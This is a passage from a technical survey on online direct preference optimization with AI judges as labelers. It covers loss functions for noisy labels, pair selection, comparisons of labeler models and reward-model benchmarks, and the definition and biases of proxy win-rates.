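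When $P_J = 1$, the average loss also has no minimum at which training would stop. It becomes $-\log\sigma(h)$, which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. On a fixed pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy no longer affects the result. The same problem can arise when the true preference is 80%, because a pair with only one or two labels will often look unanimous.

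They also explain why RLHF may suffer less from all-or-nothing labels. A reward model trained on such labels should in theory assign infinite score differences, but in practice regularization keeps its scores finite, which restrains the policy. An online DPO loop with a reward model also has finite scores, but it loses this restraint when it reduces them to a winner and a loser.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that minimizing the DPO loss drives the margin on every pair to infinity if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy is flexible enough to set each response's probability separately. This holds for any positive $\beta$, which can slow the margin's growth but can't stop it. The loss still goes down if the preferred response's probability falls by a factor of 100,000, as long as the rejected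 response's falls by far more. The lost probability can go to responses that no judge has evaluated.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO as a remedy. It maximizes the probability of winning instead of its log-odds. Probabilities can't exceed one, so the reward for winning every comparison is finite. In the notation used here, the loss on a pair is $(h - \tfrac12)^2$. The average loss is minimized at a margin of 0.5 when the labels are unanimous and at 0.3 when they split 80 to 20.

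In online training, however, the policy sees each pair only briefly. With four updates per batch, as in the loop that Oh and colleagues ran, there are too few updates for any single margin to grow without bound. The policy also shares its parameters across prompts, so updates from different pairs combine. If responses with bullet points win 80% of otherwise similar comparisons, some updates favor bullet points and others disfavor them, and together they act a little like a soft label of 0.8.

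A fixed scoring rule keeps ranking new responses in the same order, so the updates keep favoring the responses it ranks highest. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how quickly the updates shrink. $\beta$ still affects how quickly they shrink. The weight on a pair drops below 1% once $h$ passes about 4.6, which takes a change of 46 in the log-odds between the responses at $\beta = 0.1$, but only 4.6 at $\beta = 1$.

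Fixed labels can also magnify a slight bias. If two responses are equally good and the longer one gets a bonus of 0.1, random draws would pick the longer response 52.5% of the time, while the fixed rule picks it every time.

Even so, IPO's finite target has no clear practical advantage online. He, Zhao and colleagues trained models with both methods on an LLM judge's choices, then used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the models' responses with reference responses. DPO had the higher win rate on summaries (78.5% to 76.3%) and helpfulness (89.8% to 79.7%), while IPO's was slightly higher on harmlessness (84.9% to 83.6%). Runaway margins are a serious problem on a small fixed dataset, but these results don't suggest that they largely determine the outcome of a short online run.

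### Random pairs and best-versus-worst pairs

With fixed labels, the choice of pairs affects what the policy learns. It would affect only the speed of learning if the judge's labels followed Bradley-Terry exactly and the policy could fit every preference. Lanchantin and colleagues chose the standard best-versus-worst method because it is simple and stable. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that five candidates per prompt are enough for significant gains.

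A simple model shows what the method gains. Let a judge's score be the sum of true quality and an independent error, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one across the responses to a prompt. The average gaps between the higher- and lower-scoring response in a pair are then:

| How the loop forms the pair | Gap in quality | Gap in error | Chance that the label is right |
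|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 0.8 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Best and worst of 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 92% |
| Best and worst of 200 | 3.9 | 3.9 | over 99% |

Taking extremes makes the labels much more accurate, but it selects for the judge's error as strongly as for quality, so the gap in error between winner and loser grows at the same rate as the gap in quality. Errors that are unrelated from one prompt to the next average out. But if the errors come from a preference for length, the winners in the second row are consistently longer than the losers, and the length gap is twice that in the first row.

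Rare flaws in the judge are more dangerous than the normal distribution suggests. Suppose one response in 100 contains a feature that makes the judge mistakenly give it a top score. Such a response appears in 2% of random pairs, but it wins in about 5% of best-versus-worst pairs with five candidates and 87% with 200. The judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs would hardly reveal the problem.

Xiao and colleagues tested larger candidate sets. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four SFT models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Adding candidates did not steadily improve results on AlpacaEval 2 and often made them worse.

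In one experiment, researchers picked seven points in each prompt's distribution of response scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They then trained a policy on each of the 21 pairs of these points. The best results usually came from a winner two standard deviations above the mean and a loser two below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on those pairs had a length-controlled win-rate of 48.2%, about three percentage points higher than when it was trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With a winner two standard deviations above the mean and a loser one above it, the win-rate was only 34.6%.

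These results don't fit the idea that over-scored winners caused the decline, because choosing the highest-scored response as the winner worked well as long as the loser wasn't the lowest-scored. Perhaps the worst of 200 responses is often so broken that the policy learns little from rejecting it. Best-versus-worst pairs also had the lowest training loss of the six kinds that Xiao and colleagues tracked, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting. When they took the loser from only five samples and the winner from all of them, performance improved with more samples, up to a point. They sampled from the SFT model before training, so the experiment doesn't show how errors build up when the policy keeps adapting to the judge.

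The quality of both responses matters, as well as the gap between them. *AIR* (2025) compares pairs with a similar spread of margins but different absolute scores. Training on pairs whose winner scored at least 8 produced an average score across several benchmarks 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less. A DPO label doesn't record this difference, so the pair-selection step has to account for it.

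Choosing pairs at random avoids a second layer of selection by the judge. Oh and colleagues found random pairs hard to beat, but they compared them with pairs selected by uncertainty, not with pairs of extremes.

### Losses that allow for imperfect labels

Several methods change the loss to account for noise or to restore the lost margins. Each relies on an assumption about the judge. In the table, $h$ is the policy's margin in favor of the judge's winner, $\hat p$ is the judge's stated probability that the winner is better, and $d$ is the judge's score for the winner minus its score for the loser. The third column gives the $h$ that minimizes the loss when a pair always gets the same label.

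| Method | Loss on one pair | Best margin | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(h)$ | None (unlimited) | Labels are random draws from Bradley-Terry |
| Conservative DPO | $-\hat p\log\sigma(h) - (1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-h)$ | $\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$ | The judge's probabilities are accurate |
| Geometric DPO | $-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)h\big)$ | None (unlimited) | Unsure labels deserve less weight |
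| Robust DPO | $\frac{-(1-e)\log\sigma(h) + e\log\sigma(-h)}{1-2e}$ | None (unlimited) | Flips are random, at a known and uniform rate |
| DPO with an offset | $-\log\sigma(h - \alpha f(d))$ | None (unlimited) | Larger score gaps mean larger quality gaps |
| Reward distillation | $(d - h)^2$ | $d$ | Score gaps are accurate in size |

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses soft labels. With a reward model as judge, a loop can set $\hat p = \sigma(d)$, and the optimum is again the reference policy times $\exp(r_J/\beta)$. This has the same effect on average as drawing each label at random with probability $\hat p$, but with less noise. The policy still reproduces any errors in the judge's reward. Some versions use one value of $\hat p$ for all pairs, such as 0.9, which limits every margin to about 2.2 but does not restore the differences between pairs.

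*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) criticizes conservative DPO for using updates on near-ties to pull the two responses back toward balance, even though either is acceptable. Its method multiplies the margin by $2\hat p - 1$, which is 0.9 for a label with 95% confidence and 0.1 for one with 55%. In experiments with soft labels from PaLM 2-L, the method outperformed conservative DPO when most labels had only moderate confidence. It changes how much each pair counts but does not cap the margin on any pair.

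An LLM judge may label preferences better by scoring each response separately than by choosing between two. He, Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on about 1,000 human-labeled pairs per task. Scoring agreed with the human labels more often for every model and task they report, even when they averaged the choices over both orders of the responses. For GPT-4, agreement on helpfulness was 73.8% with scores and 73.7% with choices, but on harmlessness it was 79.1% with scores and 55.6% with choices.

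Robust DPO, the corrected method that Chowdhury and colleagues analyze, subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label. At a flip rate of 30%, the observed label gets a weight of 1.75 and the opposite label a weight of −0.75. Averaged over right and wrong labels, the result equals the loss that clean labels would have given. These weights make its updates larger than ordinary DPO's, whereas conservative DPO, which also assumes noisy labels, makes smaller ones. In the film-review experiment with 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO kept an average reward of 0.99, while ordinary DPO ended at 0.88 and conservative DPO at 0.83.

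The researchers in that experiment flipped labels at random and at a known rate, as the method assumes. A judge with a length bias violates this assumption. In the earlier example, the judge picked the better response 38% of the time when it was shorter and 92% when it was longer, which looks like a flip rate of 17% overall. Correcting for that rate worsens the bias, because it changes the two figures to 31% and an impossible 115%, moving both further from the true value of 73%. A reward model that always gives the same pair the same label causes another problem. No opposite labels balance the larger updates, so the loss on that pair falls without a lower bound.

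Margin-aware losses use the difference between the judge's scores for the two responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts an offset from the policy's margin that increases with this difference, so a narrow win requires a smaller change in the policy than a decisive one. In an experiment that trained GPT2-large to write positive reviews, most of the best trade-offs between reward and distance from the starting model came from this method rather than DPO. But the classifier that set the offsets was also the true reward in that experiment, whereas a biased judge would give its largest offsets to some of its worst mistakes.

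Reward distillation, from Fisch and colleagues, trains the policy's margin to equal the difference between the judge's scores for the two responses. It has a finite optimum and doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, but its target depends on the reward model's scale. They therefore add a version that uses several reward models and optimizes for the least favorable one. To test it, they used one reward model as the ground truth to label pairs of summaries, then built training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The targets came from five reward models trained on subsets with different proportions of longer winners.

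Fisch and colleagues report that distillation, particularly its pessimistic versions, did significantly better than DPO and IPO when the data had a length bias, and about as well when it didn't. Every label in those datasets was correct, and the bias came only from which pairs they included. A judge that mislabels pairs because of their length is a harder case. Using several reward models can help in that case only if at least one is roughly free of the bias, which is unlikely if they all learned from the same judge's labels.

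## Experiments on the choice of labeling judge

To find out which judge makes the best labeler, researchers would have to train one policy per judge, keep everything else the same and compare the policies. Few experiments do this. Most also change the responses, the training algorithm or the starting model, so it is hard to tell how much the judge affected the outcome.

### The original test of online AI feedback

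Guo and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2-XS with labels from the much larger PaLM 2-L. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful or harmless replies to prompts from HH-RLHF. For comparison, they trained offline DPO policies from the same SFT models, using each dataset's human-labeled pairs.

On summaries, offline DPO's win-rate against the SFT model dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps, according to Gemini Pro. Online DPO's kept rising and took the lead after about 4,000. PaLM 2-L showed the same pattern when it did the evaluating. The researchers then chose the best checkpoint of each method, partly by Gemini Pro's win-rates, and asked three people to compare the responses and score them from 1 to 5:

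| Task | People preferred online DPO | Tie | People preferred offline DPO | Mean quality, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

Online feedback also improved results with other losses. People preferred online IPO's summaries to offline IPO's by 64.81% to 3.71%. For SLiC, a related method that stops widening the margin once it is large enough, the figures were 71.43% and 1.59%.

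Because people made these judgments, they are good evidence that the whole method works. They don't isolate the judge's effect, though, because online DPO replaced both the old responses with fresh ones and the human labels with PaLM 2-L's. Lanchantin and colleagues, whose experiment in the first section used one reward model throughout, found that fresh responses alone can bring a large gain.

### Larger and smaller labelers

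Guo and colleagues came closer to isolating the judge's effect when they repeated the summarization experiment with smaller PaLM 2 models as labelers. The table gives online DPO's win-rate against four other policies, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator. The RLHF policy used a reward model trained on human labels, and the RLAIF policy used one trained on PaLM 2-L's labels.

| Labeler | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
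|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% |

Comparing policies with the SFT baseline understates how much the choice of labeler matters. Even the smallest labeler produced a policy that beat the SFT model most of the time, which left only 13 points for a better labeler to gain. Against offline DPO, switching from the smallest labeler to a better one raised the win-rate by 46 points.

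The results with the smallest labeler, PaLM 2-XS, also help to separate the effect of fresh responses from that of the judge. Online DPO still had fresh responses, but it lost to offline DPO in 64% of comparisons, though people rated the two about equally, at 3.41 and 3.46. So on this task, fresh responses labeled by a weak judge were no better than old responses labeled by people, and much of online DPO's lead depended on PaLM 2-L. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the two smaller labelers agreed with people, so it isn't clear how much extra labeling accuracy produced the gain.

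A labeler can still improve a policy larger than itself. On helpfulness, PaLM 2-S trained with PaLM 2-XS's labels won 77.36% of comparisons against its SFT model and 59.44% against offline DPO. With PaLM 2-L's labels, those win rates were 92.19% and 89.26%. Guo and colleagues argue that a smaller labeler can help because choosing the better of two responses is easier than writing a good one.

The prompt can matter as much as the labeler's size. The earlier PaLM 2-L prompt for the shortest responses lowered the policy's human rating on the helpfulness task by 0.82 points, while replacing PaLM 2-L with PaLM 2-XS lowered the rating on summarization by 0.54. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

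### A fixed reward model against PaLM 2-L

Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO using the reward model from their RLAIF baseline to label preferences. The resulting policy beat the RLAIF policy but won under 30% of comparisons against the policy trained on PaLM 2-L's labels. They concluded that LLMs provide better online feedback than reward models.

The result supports a narrower conclusion because the reward model had learned from PaLM 2-L's labels, on responses collected before training, and so imitated the judge it was compared with. It could have lost because it imitated PaLM 2-L imperfectly, had too little capacity, or had to label responses that had drifted away from those it learned from. Guo and colleagues don't report its size or its accuracy during training. The evaluation may also have favored PaLM 2-L, since Gemini Pro judged summaries with the same prompt as the labeler. No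 people rated this comparison.

Their results with smaller labelers are evidence that LLM judges aren't better labelers in general. Online DPO with the fixed reward model beat the RLAIF policy, whereas online DPO with PaLM 2-XS won only 41.3% of its comparisons with that policy. If both comparisons used the same task, the reward model was probably a better labeler than the small LLM judge. The labeler's size seems to matter more here than whether it is a reward model or an LLM.

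PaLM 2-L's weights stayed fixed throughout training, like the reward model's. Its much broader training may have protected it as the policy changed, because the policy's new responses would differ less from its training data.

### Retraining the labeler

A reward model need not stay fixed. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, keep training it on the policy's latest responses. Their loop works as follows:

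1. Train an initial policy and reward model on 1,600 pairs with gold labels, meaning labels from the judge that the experiment treats as correct.
2. Sample pairs from the current policy, label them with the reward model and update the policy with the DPO loss.
3. At intervals, send a small selection of recent pairs to the gold judge. The selection can be random or favor pairs to which the reward model gives similar scores.
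4. Update the reward model on the new gold labels, train the policy on them too, and return to step 2.

The gold judge supplies at most a few thousand labels, while the reward model supplies tens of thousands. The reward model trains only on the gold labels, so its own labeling errors don't enter its training data.

Most of the experiments used small models and artificial tasks with a known reward. One task was to fit as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short response, and another was to solve arithmetic expressions step by step. Singhal and colleagues first trained a reward model on 50,000 gold pairs and left it fixed. Online DPO with this reward model as the labeler beat offline DPO on the same 50,000 pairs in all four tasks. On a task that rewarded distinct nouns, for example, online DPO achieved an average reward of 33.2, compared with 12 for offline DPO. Even a fixed reward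 model can thus usefully extend a set of labels to new responses.

The fixed reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own outputs fell during training, at times to about 50% on the word-list and arithmetic tasks, no better than guessing. Under D2PO, the reward model's accuracy held up or improved, although it learned from far fewer gold labels. On the word-list task, D2PO needed about 100 new gold labels to reach a reward that took 300 when the policy learned from gold labels alone.

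D2PO's gains were less certain on other tasks. It had no clear advantage on arithmetic. In a more realistic test, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on chat prompts, with either GPT-4 or a strong reward model as the gold judge. D2PO reached a higher gold reward than the alternatives on the same small budget, but results on AlpacaEval 2.0 showed no consistent pattern, and all the policies had win-rates between about 6% and 10%. A fixed labeler's accuracy also probably falls faster on artificial tasks, because a policy that learns to cram in listed words soon writes text unlike anything in the original data.

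Singhal and colleagues also tested whether the labeler has to be a reward model. A separate copy of the language model, trained with DPO on gold labels only, worked about as well as a reward model. They also tried the policy itself as the labeler, comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two responses. This mostly worked worse. Training failed to converge on two of the four tasks, though on one of the others it was the best option. They suspect that training on its own noisy labels damaged the policy's ability to judge, a problem that a separate labeler avoids.

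Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on the price of gold labels. In these experiments, 500 GPT-4 labels cost $60, or 12 cents each. Lambert estimated in 2026 that a frontier model's label costs less than a cent, so a developer who trusts such a model can use it to label every pair. Retraining makes more sense when the gold labels come from people.

### Scores instead of choices

A developer can ask an LLM judge for scores or for a choice between responses. He, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the labeler for training in *Direct Advantage Regression* (DAR). As in the earlier comparison, it agreed with people more when it gave scores than when it made choices, by 3.6 percentage points on summaries, 2.1 on helpfulness and 6.7 on harmlessness.

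DAR is a new algorithm for training on these scores. It samples several responses, subtracts their average score from each score, and trains the policy to imitate the responses. It gives exponentially more weight to responses that score well above average, and less to those that are much more likely under the policy than under the reference policy. The table compares DAR with other methods for training Qwen2-7B, using win-rates judged by GPT-4-Turbo. PPO and RLOO are reinforcement learning algorithms, and "best-of-N imitation" means fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of several responses.

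| Training method | Labels | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Choices | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO | Scores | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | Scores | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Best-of-N imitation | Scores | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| DAR | Scores | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

DAR had the highest win-rate on every task, which He, Zhao and colleagues count in favor of AI scores. They also report that the methods trained on scores needed three to five times fewer labels. But every row that changes the labels also changes the algorithm. The last four methods were all trained on the same judge's scores, and their win-rates on summaries range from 65.9% to 98.3%, so the algorithm matters a great deal.

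The results across tasks also don't suggest that more accurate labels explain DAR's lead. Scoring improved agreement most on harmlessness, where DAR's lead over online DPO was smallest, at 2.3 points. A cleaner test would run online DPO twice, once with the judge's choices as labels and once with the higher-scoring response labeled as preferred.

### Labels from a judge's internal states

A judge may also compute information that its answer leaves out. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested this in *Opening LLM Judges* by training probes, which are small classifiers that predict the human-preferred response from the internal activations of an unmodified judge.

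The researchers tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, averaged over both orders of the two answers. The most accurate probes reached 84.6%. Always picking the shorter answer would score 79.9% here, so a probe could do well by learning that rule. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with about 50% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

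To see whether the extra information helps in training, they labeled the same pairs using verdicts, a probe and gold labels, then trained small policies on each set with DPO. The last three columns show accuracy on held-out gold pairs.

| Benchmark and judge | Policy size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 7B judge | 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, 7B judge | 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
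| RewardBench 2, 7B judge | 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 9B judge | 1.5B | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge | 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

Mukherjee and Sitaram count probe labels as better in the first four cases. They treat the last as a tie, because a second run with the same settings showed no difference. The gains on LLMBar are large, though its test set has only 80 pairs. The gains on RewardBench 2 are at most 2.5 points.

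These results are hard to apply to an online loop. The policies learned from fixed benchmark pairs, and the test measured how well they ranked other models' responses. In the *Ultra-DPO* experiment described in the first section, that kind of accuracy kept improving while the policy's own responses got worse. Unlike the verdicts, the probes also need human labels, and Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a probe trained on one benchmark doesn't transfer well to another. Like D2PO's reward model, a probe might therefore need retraining as the policy's responses change.

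Across eight benchmarks, probes helped most where length alone predicted the human label. On HH-RLHF, where length predicts almost nothing, a probe reached 56.3%, while the judges' order-averaged verdicts reached 58.2%. Probe labels would probably add little for the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts that many online DPO experiments use.

### Benchmark accuracy and training value

Training a policy for every candidate judge is expensive, so developers would like to choose a judge by its benchmark scores. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to find out which scores predict the result of training, and presented it in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. LMArena, the evaluation platform that runs Chatbot Arena, describes the training experiment in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

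The researchers sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each labeled this pool, and the researchers used DPO to train one policy on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the policies blind, casting 12,190 votes. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on human preferences for hard prompts, its accuracy at picking correct answers over incorrect ones, and the resulting policy's Arena score. The starting model scored 1178.

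| Labeler | Human preference, hard prompts | Correctness | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
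| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine labelers produced policies that people rated no better than the starting model. The differences between policies were modest, though. The best and worst were 44 points apart on the Arena's scale, which means the best would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Larger reward models weren't reliably better. InternLM2's 7B model beat its 20B model, and Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, came last.

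Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the Arena score among the measures tested, with a correlation of about 0.7 in the table. LMArena found a higher correlation, 0.80, using roughly each labeler's worst results across categories such as math and coding. This suggests that a policy can exploit any domain in which the labeler is weak. But with only nine labelers, this correlation has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the researchers tried many measures before finding it.

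RewardBench was a much worse predictor. Frick and colleagues found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. They note that such benchmarks often contain artificially created errors, which may not resemble the mistakes a policy makes.

A judge that ranks models well can still be a poor labeler for training, because it may be inaccurate on single pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of 20 chatbots on hard prompts had a 0.95 rank correlation with the human ranking, but the model had the lowest pair accuracy in the table and produced one of the worst policies. Errors on single pairs can average out over the thousands of comparisons behind a ranking, but in training each one becomes a wrong label.

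PPE used fixed responses from the starting model, so it couldn't detect a labeler that fails later, as the policy changes. Newer experiments suggest that such failures are common, though they use reinforcement learning instead of DPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models that were about equally good at picking the best of several responses, according to a gold reward model. In PPO training, two of them soon led to worse policies, according to the same gold model. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative judges had similar benchmark accuracy, but one improved the policy while the other caused its performance to collapse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its rankings of reward models matched their rankings in PPO training better than those of two earlier benchmarks did, but the rank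 correlation was only 0.37.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain theoretically why a reward model's accuracy isn't enough for reinforcement learning. They define reward variance as the variance of the model's scores over responses the current policy is likely to write. When this variance is low, changing the policy does little to increase the reward, so training is slow. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer.

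Suppose a reward model scores three responses at 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, in the correct order. A second model scores them at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, which reverses the last two. The first model is perfectly accurate but barely separates the responses, so reinforcement learning could progress faster with the second. In experiments, Razin and colleagues found cases where training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

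The argument doesn't carry over directly to online DPO, where fixed labels discard the size of the score difference. The first reward model would label all three pairs correctly and the second only two, so the first should be the better labeler. Variance matters again for losses that use the size of the difference, such as reward distillation.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another, a result that applies more easily to DPO. They warn that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's responses can be a misleading guide to its accuracy on the policy's own. D2PO's fixed reward model is an extreme example. A developer choosing a labeler for online DPO could sample pairs from the policy at several points in a trial run, have people label a few hundred, and measure each candidate labeler's accuracy on those.

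### A better labeler or better SFT data

All these experiments take the starting model as given. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) argues that a weak starting model can make AI feedback look more useful than it is. In a common recipe, GPT-3.5 writes the responses for supervised fine-tuning, and the stronger GPT-4 then labels the preference pairs. The policy may improve because it is learning GPT-4's standards for the first time, and it could also have learned them by imitating GPT-4's responses.

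The experiment compared two ways of training several pretrained models on a fixed set of prompts. One followed the common recipe of using 10% of the prompts for fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses and the rest for offline DPO with GPT-4's labels. The other used all the prompts for fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses, with no preference training. GPT-4 then judged the resulting models on AlpacaEval.

AI feedback raised win-rates by more than 10 points for most models that were first trained on GPT-3.5's responses. But training on GPT-4's responses alone worked as well or better for every model. When the policy learned first from GPT-4's responses and then from its labels, the labels added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. The same model acted as labeler and evaluator, which should have favored the policies trained on its preferences, so it is more striking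 that they did no better than those trained by imitation.

To explain this, Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 actions. A strong teacher's actions ranked around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. The student improved when it learned from preferences between its own actions, but it improved more when it imitated the teacher, because it rarely took a good action that the labels could reinforce.

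Online DPO should suffer less from this problem, since the judge compares better responses as the policy improves. Sharma and colleagues trained on fixed pairs, each with one response from the teacher and one from the SFT model, so their results don't show how much an online loop would help. Guo and colleagues' results also suggest that a stronger judge isn't always necessary. Their smallest labeler, PaLM 2-XS, was no larger than the policy, yet a policy trained on its labels won 82.31% of comparisons with the SFT model.

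Guo and colleagues didn't fine-tune a policy on PaLM 2-L's own summaries. Without that comparison, the 95.24% win-rate for its labels shows that the policy could improve by learning from PaLM 2-L, but not that labeling pairs was the best way to use PaLM 2-L for training.

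## What a proxy win-rate measures and how to correct it

A proxy win-rate estimates how often an evaluating judge prefers the policy's responses to a baseline's. It can be higher or lower than the human win-rate, which is how often people would prefer them. Researchers can estimate the human win-rate by combining the judge's verdicts with some human labels, but only if the labels cover the right responses.

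### The definition

For a test prompt $x$, let $y$ be a response from the policy $\pi$ and $y_0$ a response from the baseline $b$. The judge's verdict $v(x,y,y_0)$ is 1 if the policy's response wins and 0 if it loses. The win-rate is the average verdict over prompts and over both models' responses:

$$W(\pi,b) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim b(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y,y_0)\big]$$

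Researchers usually estimate a proxy win-rate from one response per model to each prompt. The win-rate measures the policy together with its sampling settings. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled training responses at a temperature of 1.0 but test responses at 0.6, which favors the policy's most likely words, so their win-rates are based on less varied responses than the ones labeled in training.

Ties need a rule too. In Guo and colleagues' human evaluation of summaries, 28.57% of the comparisons between online and offline DPO were ties. Those votes support three different win-rates:

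| Rule for ties | Win-rate of online DPO |
|---|---|
| Count only outright wins | 63.7% |
| Count a tie as half a win | 78.0% |
| Leave ties out | 89.2% |

A similar choice arises when a judge returns probabilities. If it gives the policy's response a 60% chance of being better on every prompt, averaging the probabilities gives a win-rate of 60%, while counting how often the judge favors the policy's response gives 100%. AlpacaEval averages the probabilities.

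The estimate also varies with the sample. If a policy wins 310 of 500 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around its 62% win-rate runs from about 58% to 66%. More prompts would narrow that interval but wouldn't remove the judge's bias.

### The case for win-rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win-rate is the only measure of a policy that preference data can justify without further assumptions. For a single prompt, policy response and baseline response, they require the measure to rise with the probability that the policy's response is preferred. When prompts or responses vary, the measure must weight each case by how often it occurs.

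The first condition makes the value of a single comparison an increasing function $h$ of the preference probability $p$. The second makes the overall measure a weighted average of these values. The ordinary win-rate is the case where $h(p) = p$.

Other common measures fail a condition or need an extra assumption. Accuracy at ranking a fixed set of responses gives weight to responses that the policy may never generate. Average reward is equivalent to a win-rate with log-odds as $h$, but only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The DPO loss can improve while the win-rate falls, even with fresh samples. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by win-rate.

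The choice of $h$ can change which policy looks better. Suppose policy A has a 90% chance of winning on half the prompts and a 30% chance on the rest, while policy B has a 60% chance on all of them. Both have an ordinary win-rate of 60%. With log-odds as $h$, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.41, so A ranks higher. With the logarithm of the probability, A scores −0.65 and B scores −0.51, so B ranks higher. The two conditions allow all three measures, and the ordinary win-rate is popular mainly because it is easy to read.

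The theorem also takes the source of the preferences as given, so it supports the human win-rate only if the preferences come from people. With GPT-4's preferences, it supports the win-rate according to GPT-4 and doesn't establish how close that is to the human win-rate.

### What the average leaves out

A win counts the same whether the response is slightly better or much better. A policy that fixes one clumsy phrase in every response could win 100% of its comparisons if the judge always notices the improvement, while a policy that corrects half of the baseline's wrong answers and changes nothing else could have a much lower win rate.

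Losses have the same problem. An answer that is a little too long and an answer with dangerous medical advice each count as one loss. Rare failures may not appear in the test. If a policy fails badly on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval, has about a 45% chance of containing no such failure.

A win-rate against one baseline also poorly predicts the win-rate against another. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained with the smallest labeler beat the SFT model 82.31% of the time but beat offline DPO only 35.8% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model applied to whole policies, those figures would imply that offline DPO beats the SFT model about 89% of the time. The same calculation for the policy trained with the largest labeler gives 81%. The two estimates should match, so the gap means that one strength score per policy can't reproduce all the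 win-rates. Developers who want to know whether a new policy beats their current one therefore need to compare the two policies directly.

### Controlling for length

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to write the baseline responses and to judge the comparisons. It did not correct for length at first because the people in its data also favored longer answers. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores just by making their models wordier.

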